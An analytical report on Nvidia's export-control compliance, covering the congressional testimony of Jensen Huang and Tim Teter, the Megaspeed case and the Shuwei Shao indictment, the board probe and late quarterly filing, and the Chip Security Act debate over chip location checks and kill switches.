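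### Huang, Teter and who was in charge

Before Teter's interview, Mast told reporters that Huang had pointed to Teter on export compliance and other matters, "saying, 'The buck stops here.'" The phrase may be Mast's own. According to a summary by the committee's Republican majority, Huang testified that Teter ran export-control compliance and handled customer checks and dealings with government agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*).

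General counsels often oversee export compliance, and no chief executive of a company of Nvidia's size vets buyers himself. But delegating the checks doesn't settle who is responsible for them, because the chief executive still decides how many people the general counsel gets and who wins when a sales manager objects to refusing a buyer.

Their accounts of the Megaspeed block are harder to reconcile. Teter said he told Huang "right away". Huang had told the same lawmakers a day earlier that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact", Inquisitr reports. If Teter is right, Huang personally approved at least one decision about a customer and cannot leave the whole subject to his lawyer. If Huang is right, Nvidia cut off a customer under government investigation and he did not find out for some time. That would support his claim that Teter was in charge, but it would also suggest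 that he did not supervise Teter closely. Both men were under oath. One of them may have misremembered, and emails from October 2025 could probably settle which account is correct.

According to the Select Committee, Teter did not accept responsibility either when Moolenaar asked him who was to blame for the hit to Nvidia's credibility. But the question covered more than export compliance, because much of the damage came from Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. (Jensen Huang says he had no indication of this.) A lawyer could reasonably decline responsibility for the affair and still accept that the customer checks were his job.

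Teter's job may also have been too broad, since someone who helps make sales possible is not in the best position to stop them. He oversaw the checks on buyers, but he had also helped to shape the export rules, according to a CNN report that Stanciuc cites, and had sent draft licence terms to Chinese companies that wanted H200s.

Teter was not independent of Huang, either. Asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said he had "personal feelings" about Huang's return as chief executive, partly because he believes Huang withheld information from him. The majority selected these remarks from a long interview, and Teter called the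 favour only a possibility. But if the person responsible for the checks has to wonder about his chief executive's motives, he should report to somebody else.

The chairmen criticized Huang most harshly. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they accused him of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security" and of being unable to recall basic facts. In the excerpts they highlighted, for example, he could not identify his security clearance and said he had no knowledge of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if it was legal. These answers are embarrassing, and they support the charge that he took little interest in the risks. They don't show him avoiding questions about a particular buyer, which is closer to the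 legal meaning of willful blindness.

Huang's written statement to the Senate does take "full responsibility", but for his affairs and the turmoil they caused, not for the customer checks.

### The board investigation and the late report

On 4 December 2026, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American listed companies, that its quarterly report would be late. This was the first deadline the company had missed since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Three days earlier, Kress, the chief financial officer, had told investors that the company was "well into completing" the report.

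Nvidia said it delayed its quarterly filing because the board was still investigating Huang and a former executive, and because the company had found a "material weakness" in its internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. It blamed senior management for failing to set an appropriate tone and for not reporting relationships as company policy requires. As a result, the accounting firm PwC's audit of those controls no longer holds, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia said it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts (Open Magazine, *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*) and expected to file by 9 December.

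These controls cover financial reporting, and a company can do that well while checking its customers poorly, or the reverse. But the investigation now extends to sales. The former executive is Jay Puri, Nvidia's sales chief until recently, and the board is examining his relationship with a Supermicro executive, according to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief*. According to Bot Mutiny, employees had already made reports involving him to a whistleblower hotline, and Nvidia disclosed that the outcomes had not reached the appropriate people. Nvidia has not said that the relationship affected any sale. An undisclosed relationship is a problem because colleagues vetting a server maker's deals do not know to keep the person out of the decision.

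Nvidia's board is also examining possible export-control violations, and the company cited a review of its shipments of controlled products, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Governance Probe Delays 10-Q as Jennis Trust Trustee Files Derivative Complaint*. If the board releases that review, the public could learn more about Nvidia's buyers from it than from anything Congress has published.

The board's ability to hold Huang to account is in dispute. It reinstated him in November, before its investigation had finished. Rob Jennis, trustee of a shareholder trust, alleges in a lawsuit that the directors breached their duties by doing so. Huang told senators that President Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Mollman and Feldman report that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wants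 Congress to subpoena board members.

### The reforms and how to test them

Huang listed the main changes in his statement to the Senate:

- a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new roles, to help lead the export-control team
- a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on the board of directors
- a direct line to Huang for the chief security officer, with stronger security policies and training

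The board committee addresses part of Warren's complaint, since specific directors are now responsible for export controls. How useful the new compliance officer will be depends on details that Huang left out, above all whether the officer can stop a sale and whom they report to. Reporting to Teter would leave the old arrangement largely in place, and reporting only to Huang would be worse while the board is still investigating him. It would be safest for the officer to report to the new committee, and for the committee to see every hotline complaint about a senior executive.

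Nvidia could test the new checks on old cases. It could give reviewers the files of buyers like Hao Global as they looked before their first order, mixed with those of honest companies of a similar size, and see which buyers the reviewers refuse. Without the honest companies, Nvidia could not distinguish a reviewer who spots smugglers from one who refuses everyone. The files should also omit company names, because reviewers would now recognize those of the known smugglers.

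A harder test is to hire outsiders to pose as buyers, with forged papers and a rented office, and try to order through server makers in several countries, including the United States. If the checks let through one fake buyer in ten, the chance that 30 attempts would all fail is about 4 percent, so 30 failures would be good evidence that the checks work against this kind of deception. They would be weaker evidence that the checks would stop a smuggler with inside help. Prosecutors allege such help at Supermicro, and Tom's Hardware reports that an Nvidia employee was also implicated in the affair.

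Nvidia could also publish simple figures, such as how many sales the compliance team refused, how many of those refusals management overturned, and how many chips reached a buyer after a block. The last figure would have revealed the Megaspeed imports even if Bloomberg had not reported them.

A fall in prosecutions would be much weaker evidence, at least for a few years, because cases like those of Hsu and Lui reach court a year or more after the first deals. Shortages in China are a quicker sign. Tom's Hardware reports that the crackdown by the United States and its allies has already made it harder for Chinese AI companies to get chips. But arrests, raids and Nvidia's whitelist all came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to Nvidia.

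## What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Nvidia dealt directly with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, so it cannot deny having dealt with it, as it can when a smuggler is another company's customer. Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed in 2023, accepted it as a customer, sent staff to inspect its sites and eventually added it to Nvidia's block list. Megaspeed is therefore the hardest test of Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

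No prosecutor had charged Megaspeed by 8 December 2026. The company says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

### The company, its owners and its purchases

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had belonged to 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, until 2023.

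That separation mattered legally. Since the October 2023 rule took effect, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to Malaysia. Megaspeed's ownership therefore mattered to Nvidia's reviewers, because it could determine whether a sale required a licence.

Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed was apparently hard to establish. Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Jensen Huang, had been the company's chief executive, its chairwoman and one of the people who controlled it, according to Singapore's government. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role. If the police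 had trouble establishing her role, Nvidia's reviewers may not have got an accurate answer either.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases have grown with each press investigation, partly because they measure different things. In October 2025, the New York Times put the purchases at about $2 billion. Two months later, Bloomberg counted imports of at least $4.6 billion and about 136,000 chips. That is roughly $34,000 a chip, close to the server price in the California smuggling case, so Bloomberg's import value and chip count are consistent with each other.

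Bloomberg's count of imports is a better guide to how many chips Megaspeed received than the latest figure, which is much higher. Reuters reviewed internal records of contracts worth $13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025, so it could count a single batch of servers three times, as a customer's deposit, a loan and a purchase.

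The number of chips Megaspeed imported was about equal to the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of the total smuggled to China in 2024. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because importing chips into Malaysia or Singapore is not evidence that they were diverted.

The internal records suggest that the Chinese technology company Alibaba wanted the computing power. They often mention its Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and show billions of dollars in refundable deposits, as well as agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. If Alibaba used chips that stayed in Malaysia, it did so by remote access, which may have been legal before November 2026.

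Megaspeed also dealt with a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. A seller that knew Megaspeed was a former subsidiary of a Chinese company, had Chinese money behind it and used a Chinese-linked supplier would have had good reason to ask where the chips were going, even though Megaspeed might still have been obeying the law. It is unclear whether anyone at Nvidia had connected these facts, and the deals with Alibaba's unit date from after Nvidia's first review.

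### What Nvidia could have known, and when

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short chronology of the American investigation on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) describe some earlier events from Teter's testimony.

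| Date | Event | What Nvidia knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia reviews Megaspeed and accepts it as a customer | Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Possibly nothing at first |
| Late 2024 | US authorities ask for records related to Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department carries out checks there | Both, according to Teter |
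| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin to investigate Megaspeed and other companies. Supermicro stops dealing with Megaspeed | The Singapore inquiry, by that summer at the latest. Whether it knew of Supermicro's decision is unclear |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | The request |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang. The US agencies date Nvidia's block to this month | Unclear for the inspection |
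| October 2025 | The New York Times reports on Megaspeed. Nvidia's staff cannot complete a check at a Malaysian site, and Teter orders a block | All three |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg publishes its count of Megaspeed's imports | Public |
| November 2026 | The US agencies publish their chronology | Public |
| December 2026 | Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao of diverting servers for Megaspeed | Public |

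Teter told the House committees that Nvidia's review "did not find any red flags and onboarded them in '23", AsiaOne reports. A new cloud company can have innocent reasons for lacking revenue, as can a business for having just left a Chinese parent. But a company with both characteristics cannot yet pay for its chips, and its most likely backers are in China. A reviewer who considers the two facts separately could approve such a company even after checking each one carefully.

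Still, the 2023 review is weaker grounds for criticism than Nvidia's later conduct. Megaspeed was new, Nvidia had no record of its behaviour, and the American inquiry had not begun. A clean result might justify a first order, but it could not justify continuing to sell on the same terms after US authorities had started asking about Megaspeed.

By Teter's own account, the government had asked Nvidia for records related to one of its large customers by the end of 2024. The agencies' statement mentions only the request of May 2025, so his testimony dates Nvidia's first warning about half a year earlier. Huang's remark in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion therefore came after the earlier request.

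Agencies also check deliveries to honest companies, so a request for records is not an accusation. Teter said that nobody had raised a concern about diversion at Megaspeed. When asked whether he knew of any Megaspeed chips going to China, he answered, "I don't think I know that even today."

Nvidia can also point out that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 but still had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List as of 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). If officials who could demand documents and interview the chief executive did not tell sellers to stop, it seems harsh to expect Nvidia to have recognised the problem from a records request. But investigators often stay quiet to avoid warning a suspect, and sellers have to deal with red flags whether or not the buyer is on a list.

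Nvidia's inspections are its best evidence that it tried to address concerns about Megaspeed. In October 2025 it told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe chips had been diverted. It described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud of a kind the rules allowed. Fourteen months later Teter was more careful, telling the committees that Nvidia could not rule out small-scale diversion or diversion after the visits.

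The public statement also did not mention that Nvidia's staff visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia that same month and could not open the crates there. According to Teter's testimony, Megaspeed said the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. That may have been true, and the chips may have been in crates because they were new. But Teter considered the failed visit serious enough to cut Megaspeed off. Either the statement came first and the visit changed his mind, or Nvidia defended Megaspeed in public after deciding to stop selling to it. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block.

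### June or October 2025

The two American agencies say Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter says he ordered the block in October. BIS had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May, so a June block would have come within weeks of that request, while an October block would have left a customer under federal investigation free to buy for about five months.

Teter's date has better support. He was under oath, he gave the order himself, and he connects it to a particular event, the failed visit to the Malaysian site. The later date is also less flattering to Nvidia, so he had little reason to invent it.

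The agencies have not said where they got their date. Teter said that Nvidia never gave it to them and that, as far as he knew, neither department had consulted the company before publishing it. He suggested that officials had "read it in the reporting". The agencies had some reason to prefer June, because it makes their request for records look more effective, but that does not show the date is wrong.

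Both dates could also be partly right. Inquisitr quotes Teter as saying, "I'm only sure that we did it in October," so there may have been an earlier restriction that he did not order or does not remember. Sales or compliance staff might have put a hold on one Megaspeed company in June, before Teter extended it to the whole group. EconoTimes notes earlier questions about whether the block covered Megaspeed's affiliates. Without a document from June, October is the safer date for the full block.

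Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, which would be about 22,000 chips at $35,000 each. If Bloomberg's count begins in June and Nvidia was still selling until October, some of them may have been ordinary deliveries. Any that left a server maker after October are harder to explain, unless they were already on order or came from stock that Nvidia no longer controlled.

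Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, four months before the date the agencies give for Nvidia's block and about eight months before the date Teter gives. Its compliance staff had apparently seen enough to refuse a customer that Nvidia still accepted. They may have had information that Nvidia lacked, and nobody has said whether they told Nvidia about their decision. Server makers compete with one another and may be reluctant to share the names of buyers they reject, but they all depend on Nvidia for chips, so Nvidia could have required them to report every refusal.

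### What Jensen Huang knew

Teter testified that he told Huang of the block "right away", but Huang testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later". Huang also could not confirm when Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and he did not recall knowing why. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that Huang said he could not recall when he learned of the block.

Huang's answers are compatible with each other, since a person can remember hearing something late without remembering the date. But they are weaker evidence than Teter's, because Teter describes a specific conversation in which Huang agreed to his proposal, while Huang says there was none. Each man also has an interest in his version. Teter had heard that Huang gave him "ultimate control" of export compliance, and he told the committees that it was a "team and companywide effort". A decision Huang approved fits that description better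 than one Teter made alone.

Their testimony can't resolve the conflict, though Teter's account is somewhat more likely. The conflict matters less because Jensen Huang knew about Megaspeed's troubles either way. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the transcript, as Inquisitr relays it, he attended a meeting about the Singapore government's investigation into Alice Huang, along with Jay Puri, then Nvidia's sales chief, and a lawyer for Megaspeed. Raymond Teh, another senior Nvidia executive, told Teter about the meeting in the spring or summer of 2025.

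By that summer Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, knew that a foreign government was investigating the head of a customer that had bought a great many Nvidia chips. This doesn't prove that he believed Megaspeed was diverting them, and he told the House committees that to the best of his knowledge it had not. Huang explained not knowing whether Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed by saying, "Nobody asked me," but a chief executive would normally want to know that after such a meeting.

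### The relationship and the independence of the decisions

The suspicion that Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence is unproven. China denies it, Reuters has been unable to verify it, and Jensen Huang denies sharing confidential information with her. If he had an affair with her, it would have given him a private reason to care how Nvidia treated her company, even if she never spied.

Huang argued in his interview that the relationship could not have influenced whether his staff kept him informed, since nobody knew about it. That reasonably answers the charge that they were protecting him or doing her favours. But keeping the relationship secret also prevented them from removing him from decisions about Megaspeed. When Teter recommended a block to Huang, he could not have known that Huang had a personal interest in the decision.

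No published evidence suggests that Huang influenced the review in 2023. Nvidia's contacts with the government in 2025 look worse. The committee chairmen say that Nvidia approached the US government after Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's investigation, and the Select Committee on the CCP describes the contact as "in response to" her request. Teter testified that he began talking to Megaspeed and BIS because he understood that senior executives wanted him to find out what was going on. A general counsel has good reasons to ask about an investigation into a customer, but he should do so for Nvidia's benefit, not because the customer asked the chief executive.

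YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, the head of BIS, Commerce Department investigators had to clear any contact with the company through Kessler. The department has not said who gave that instruction. The sequence is suspicious, but it does not prove that Nvidia asked for the restriction, and a senior official might have ordinary reasons to supervise contact with such an important company. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December and will probably face questions about it.

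If Teter is right that Huang accepted the block, that counts in Huang's favour, because he agreed to cut off a company that Alice Huang had run. How much it counts depends on when he agreed. In June 2025 she was still chief executive, and the block would have hurt her directly. By October she had officially been gone for more than a month, although she may still have owned a stake in the company. Huang also said that Megaspeed was a small customer by then, so agreeing would have cost Nvidia little.

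Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after the affair became public, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The employees who now have to reconstruct Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed therefore work for him again. Some of them will have to say whether he delayed a decision or asked for a favour, which would be easier if he had stayed away until the board's investigation was over.

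### The indictment of Shuwei Shao

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York made the most direct public accusation so far that Megaspeed was involved in diversion. They allege that Shao, a Chinese businessman, paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. Shao owns an electronics company affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to the indictment. His co-defendants are Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, and Chang.

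Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes messages, quoted by prosecutors, that show how the scheme allegedly got past Supermicro's checks. After the hold of late February 2025, the broker Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At the price in the California case, 1,000 servers would cost about $280 million.

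In July 2025 Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek says it used to train V3. Three months later he sent Shao a screenshot of the New York Times article about Megaspeed, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

Prosecutors refer several times to an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that this is Alice Huang, but the indictment does not accuse her of a crime. Singapore's police investigated possible false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence against her, partly because they had received limited information (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

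The allegations, if true, cast more doubt on Huang's judgement that Megaspeed was not diverting chips than on his honesty. He had told lawmakers the week before that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to "get to the bottom" of it. The prosecutors' case relies on private messages between Shao and Liaw, which Nvidia would not normally have seen.

The alleged method also limits what Nvidia's site visits could have found. Random checks can reveal that servers on a buyer's list are missing, but servers that a Japanese company ordered would not have been on Megaspeed's list. Nvidia could have checked every machine on that list, found them all, and truthfully reported finding no diversion.

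Nvidia's block list would have missed these orders too. To stop them, somebody would have had to ask why the Japanese company wanted 1,000 servers. That was mainly Supermicro's job, and prosecutors say one of its directors was working against it. Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals".

Nvidia would still be at fault if someone at the company knew who was behind the orders. Teter acknowledged that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows the chips will go to a cloud company that is diverting them. Puri is an important witness on this question because he attended the meeting about Singapore's investigation and the board is examining his relationship with a Supermicro executive. Nothing published shows that he knew about the alleged orders.

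Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. The indictment two days later charged nobody at Nvidia.

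## Nvidia's opposition to mandatory chip tracking

When Nvidia's staff could not open the crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian site in October 2025, American law did not generally require anyone to find out where the chips were. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. Its main sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Nvidia's trade association opposes the bill. In public, Nvidia itself has mostly argued against kill switches, which could disable a chip remotely.

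### What the Chip Security Act would require

The original House bill, the U.S. *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before companies could export them or transfer them abroad. The technique could use software, firmware (the chip's own built-in software), hardware or physical security, provided it was already feasible.

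The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce a wider choice of methods. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that it still has its chips, not the automatic check by which a Blackwell chip proves that it is genuine. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original ones.

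| | May 2025 bill | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted mechanisms | Location verification, by any feasible technique | Audits, attestations, location signals or others |
| Who chooses | Commerce, but location verification is compulsory | Commerce |
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting duty | Licence holders report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Companies report when a mechanism fails to rule out illegal diversion |
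| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them within two more |
| Register of locations and users | Optional | Optional |

The committee's version is slower and more flexible, but its reporting duty is stricter in one way. Suppose 500 chips in Malaysia stop responding. Under the original bill, the exporter would have to report this only if it had credible information that the chips had been moved, changed users or been tampered with. Under the committee's version, the failure to respond would have to be reported if nobody could explain or fix it within a reasonable time.

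Rehman assumes that the semiconductor industry got the deadlines extended. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga does say that the bill benefited from "industry feedback", but he also credits technical help from the Trump administration. The wider choice of mechanisms predates the March vote. A draft that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July 2025 already listed audits and certifications, so Nvidia's campaign against kill switches in August 2025 cannot explain that change.

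Huizenga revised the text again in June 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to what appears to be the House's annual defence bill. Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It could then set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as attestations for an American cloud company and location signals for a small foreign one. The reporting duty, the strictest part of the March version, became optional, since the final rule "may" include it.

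The June text also has a clause that addresses Nvidia's main complaint. It provides that nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to a chip for location verification. The clause is weaker than a ban because it does not stop Commerce from trying to require a kill switch under its other powers.

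The cost to Nvidia is unclear. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million by 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees. It expects the cost to the private sector to stay below an annual threshold of $214 million, but this estimate covers only companies' duty to provide information on request. The office leaves out the cost of the mechanisms because it does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate. Ten employees could not follow millions of chips, so exporters and their customers would have to do most of the checking.

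### The bill's progress in Congress

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the charges against Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the bill's record, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both describe bipartisan support.

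The annual defence bill met more resistance, for reasons unrelated to chips. In July, Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes the bill attractive to attach other measures to.

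By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The two companion measures are:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips
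- the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan

The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Neither chamber had voted on it by then. The agreement on chips will become law only if both chambers pass it as part of the bill and the president signs it.

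### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its case in early August 2025 in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It was written by David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal security. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the company published the post in English and Chinese, so it was also addressing worried customers in China.

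The argument has four steps:

1. A built-in control over a chip is a permanent weakness in it.
2. Hackers or hostile governments will find the weakness and use it.
3. Foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy others.
4. The United States will therefore become poorer and less secure.

The argument is much stronger against disabling a chip than against locating it, so the meaning of "control" in its first step matters. Reber's post describes controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes.) But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also urged policymakers to drop proposals for tracking in hardware.

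Reber had some reason to worry about kill switches. A few months earlier, a US lawmaker had proposed both location verification and restrictions on whether an AI chip could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. The May 2025 bill also directed Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. One such modification would make a stolen chip slow down or stop when it reaches China. The June 2026 text omits that instruction and directs Commerce to look more generally at ways of preventing tampering and unauthorised use.

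### Whether a location check creates a weakness

A kill switch requires a chip to shut down when it receives an outside command. Anyone who gained the ability to send that command could stop thousands of chips at once. Reber's post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of Nvidia's chips, and a malicious shutdown of any of these could kill people.

A location check does not require the ability to turn a chip off. The chip only has to sign a message and return it, which does not change how the chip works. A thief who copied one chip's secret key might make that chip appear to be in Singapore when it was in Shenzhen, but could not use the key to turn it off.

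Nvidia could reply that a location check still carries some risk. Any program that takes messages from a network can have a bug, and a hacker might exploit that bug to reach other parts of the system. The location data would also be sensitive, because a map of the world's AI data centres would help a foreign army choose targets.

But Nvidia already accepts much of this risk with Fleet Intelligence. A law requiring Nvidia's customers to use similar software would expose more of them to the same risk but would not create a new kind of weakness. Requiring new hardware would be riskier, because a company can usually fix software after delivery but cannot replace a faulty circuit in a chip it has sold. The June text does not direct Commerce to require new hardware.

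Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in 1993. It was meant to keep calls private from everyone except officials with legal authority, who could get the keys. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could use the encryption while preventing officials from decrypting their calls. Few people wanted the chip, and the government soon abandoned it.

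The Clipper chip only partly supports Nvidia's argument. Blaze showed that a Clipper chip's owner could evade government access, not that a criminal could use that access against the owner. A smuggler who faked a chip's location would likewise be evading tracking. This gives reason to doubt that tracking would work, but the faked location would not harm an honest hospital or cloud company. Clipper's commercial failure is better evidence for Nvidia, since it suggests that customers avoid products they know a government can get into.

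### Whether customers would leave

Nvidia can point to recent distrust of its chips in China. On 31 July 2025, soon after the United States had cleared the H20 for sale again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator spoke of "serious security issues" and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

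Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. If that is true, American proposals and discussions were enough to put a product under suspicion before any law had passed. Nvidia could fairly argue that a law requiring such features would strengthen the grounds for suspicion and make it harder to dispel.

The summons is still weak evidence about customers in general. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its regulator had another reason to find fault with the H20. The regulator also objected to tracking and remote shutdown together, and a customer who would refuse a chip that Washington could turn off might accept one that only reported which country it was in. Most importantly, the controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China, so a Chinese buyer has far more to fear from a location check than a Malaysian or French buyer does.

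China later let ByteDance and Tencent import H200s, even though Nvidia had announced its Fleet Intelligence software eight months before the first deliveries. The software may have drawn little attention because it was optional and not well suited to that generation of chips. As long as Nvidia expects no data-centre revenue from China, it cannot lose much business there because of the Act.

The better test is how buyers in other countries react, and so far there is little sign that they would leave. Nvidia probably doesn't expect many neoclouds outside the United States to switch suppliers, since it decided to require Fleet Intelligence there. Their dependence on Nvidia's software also makes switching difficult.

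Some governments may object more strongly to tracking by Washington than to tracking by Nvidia. The Act would let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. A ministry that builds a national data centre might accept a supplier's dashboard but refuse to appear on an American government list. The June text requires Commerce to propose ways to apply the rules in countries with strict data laws, so its drafters evidently expected some friction.

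### Whether the United States would lose

Huang told the Senate in a written statement in December 2026 that the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The bill's sponsors share this aim, and wrote in their May 2025 text that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world. They expect tracking to help because a government that can detect smuggling may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to friendly countries.

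The November 2026 rule on remote access gives this argument some force, because BIS cited the risk of diversion when it began to require licences for Malaysia and four other countries. Reliable evidence that chips in Malaysia were staying there would have made that decision harder to justify. Nvidia may therefore be losing sales because nobody can check where its chips are, and not only because customers fear being tracked. But the Act calls only for recommendations and would not oblige Commerce to relax any restrictions in return.

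Nvidia's argument would be more persuasive if Chinese chips were about as good as its own and available in large numbers, because buyers who disliked tracking could then buy those instead. The June text allows for this possibility by requiring Commerce to assess foreign chips each year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with figures to support its decision.

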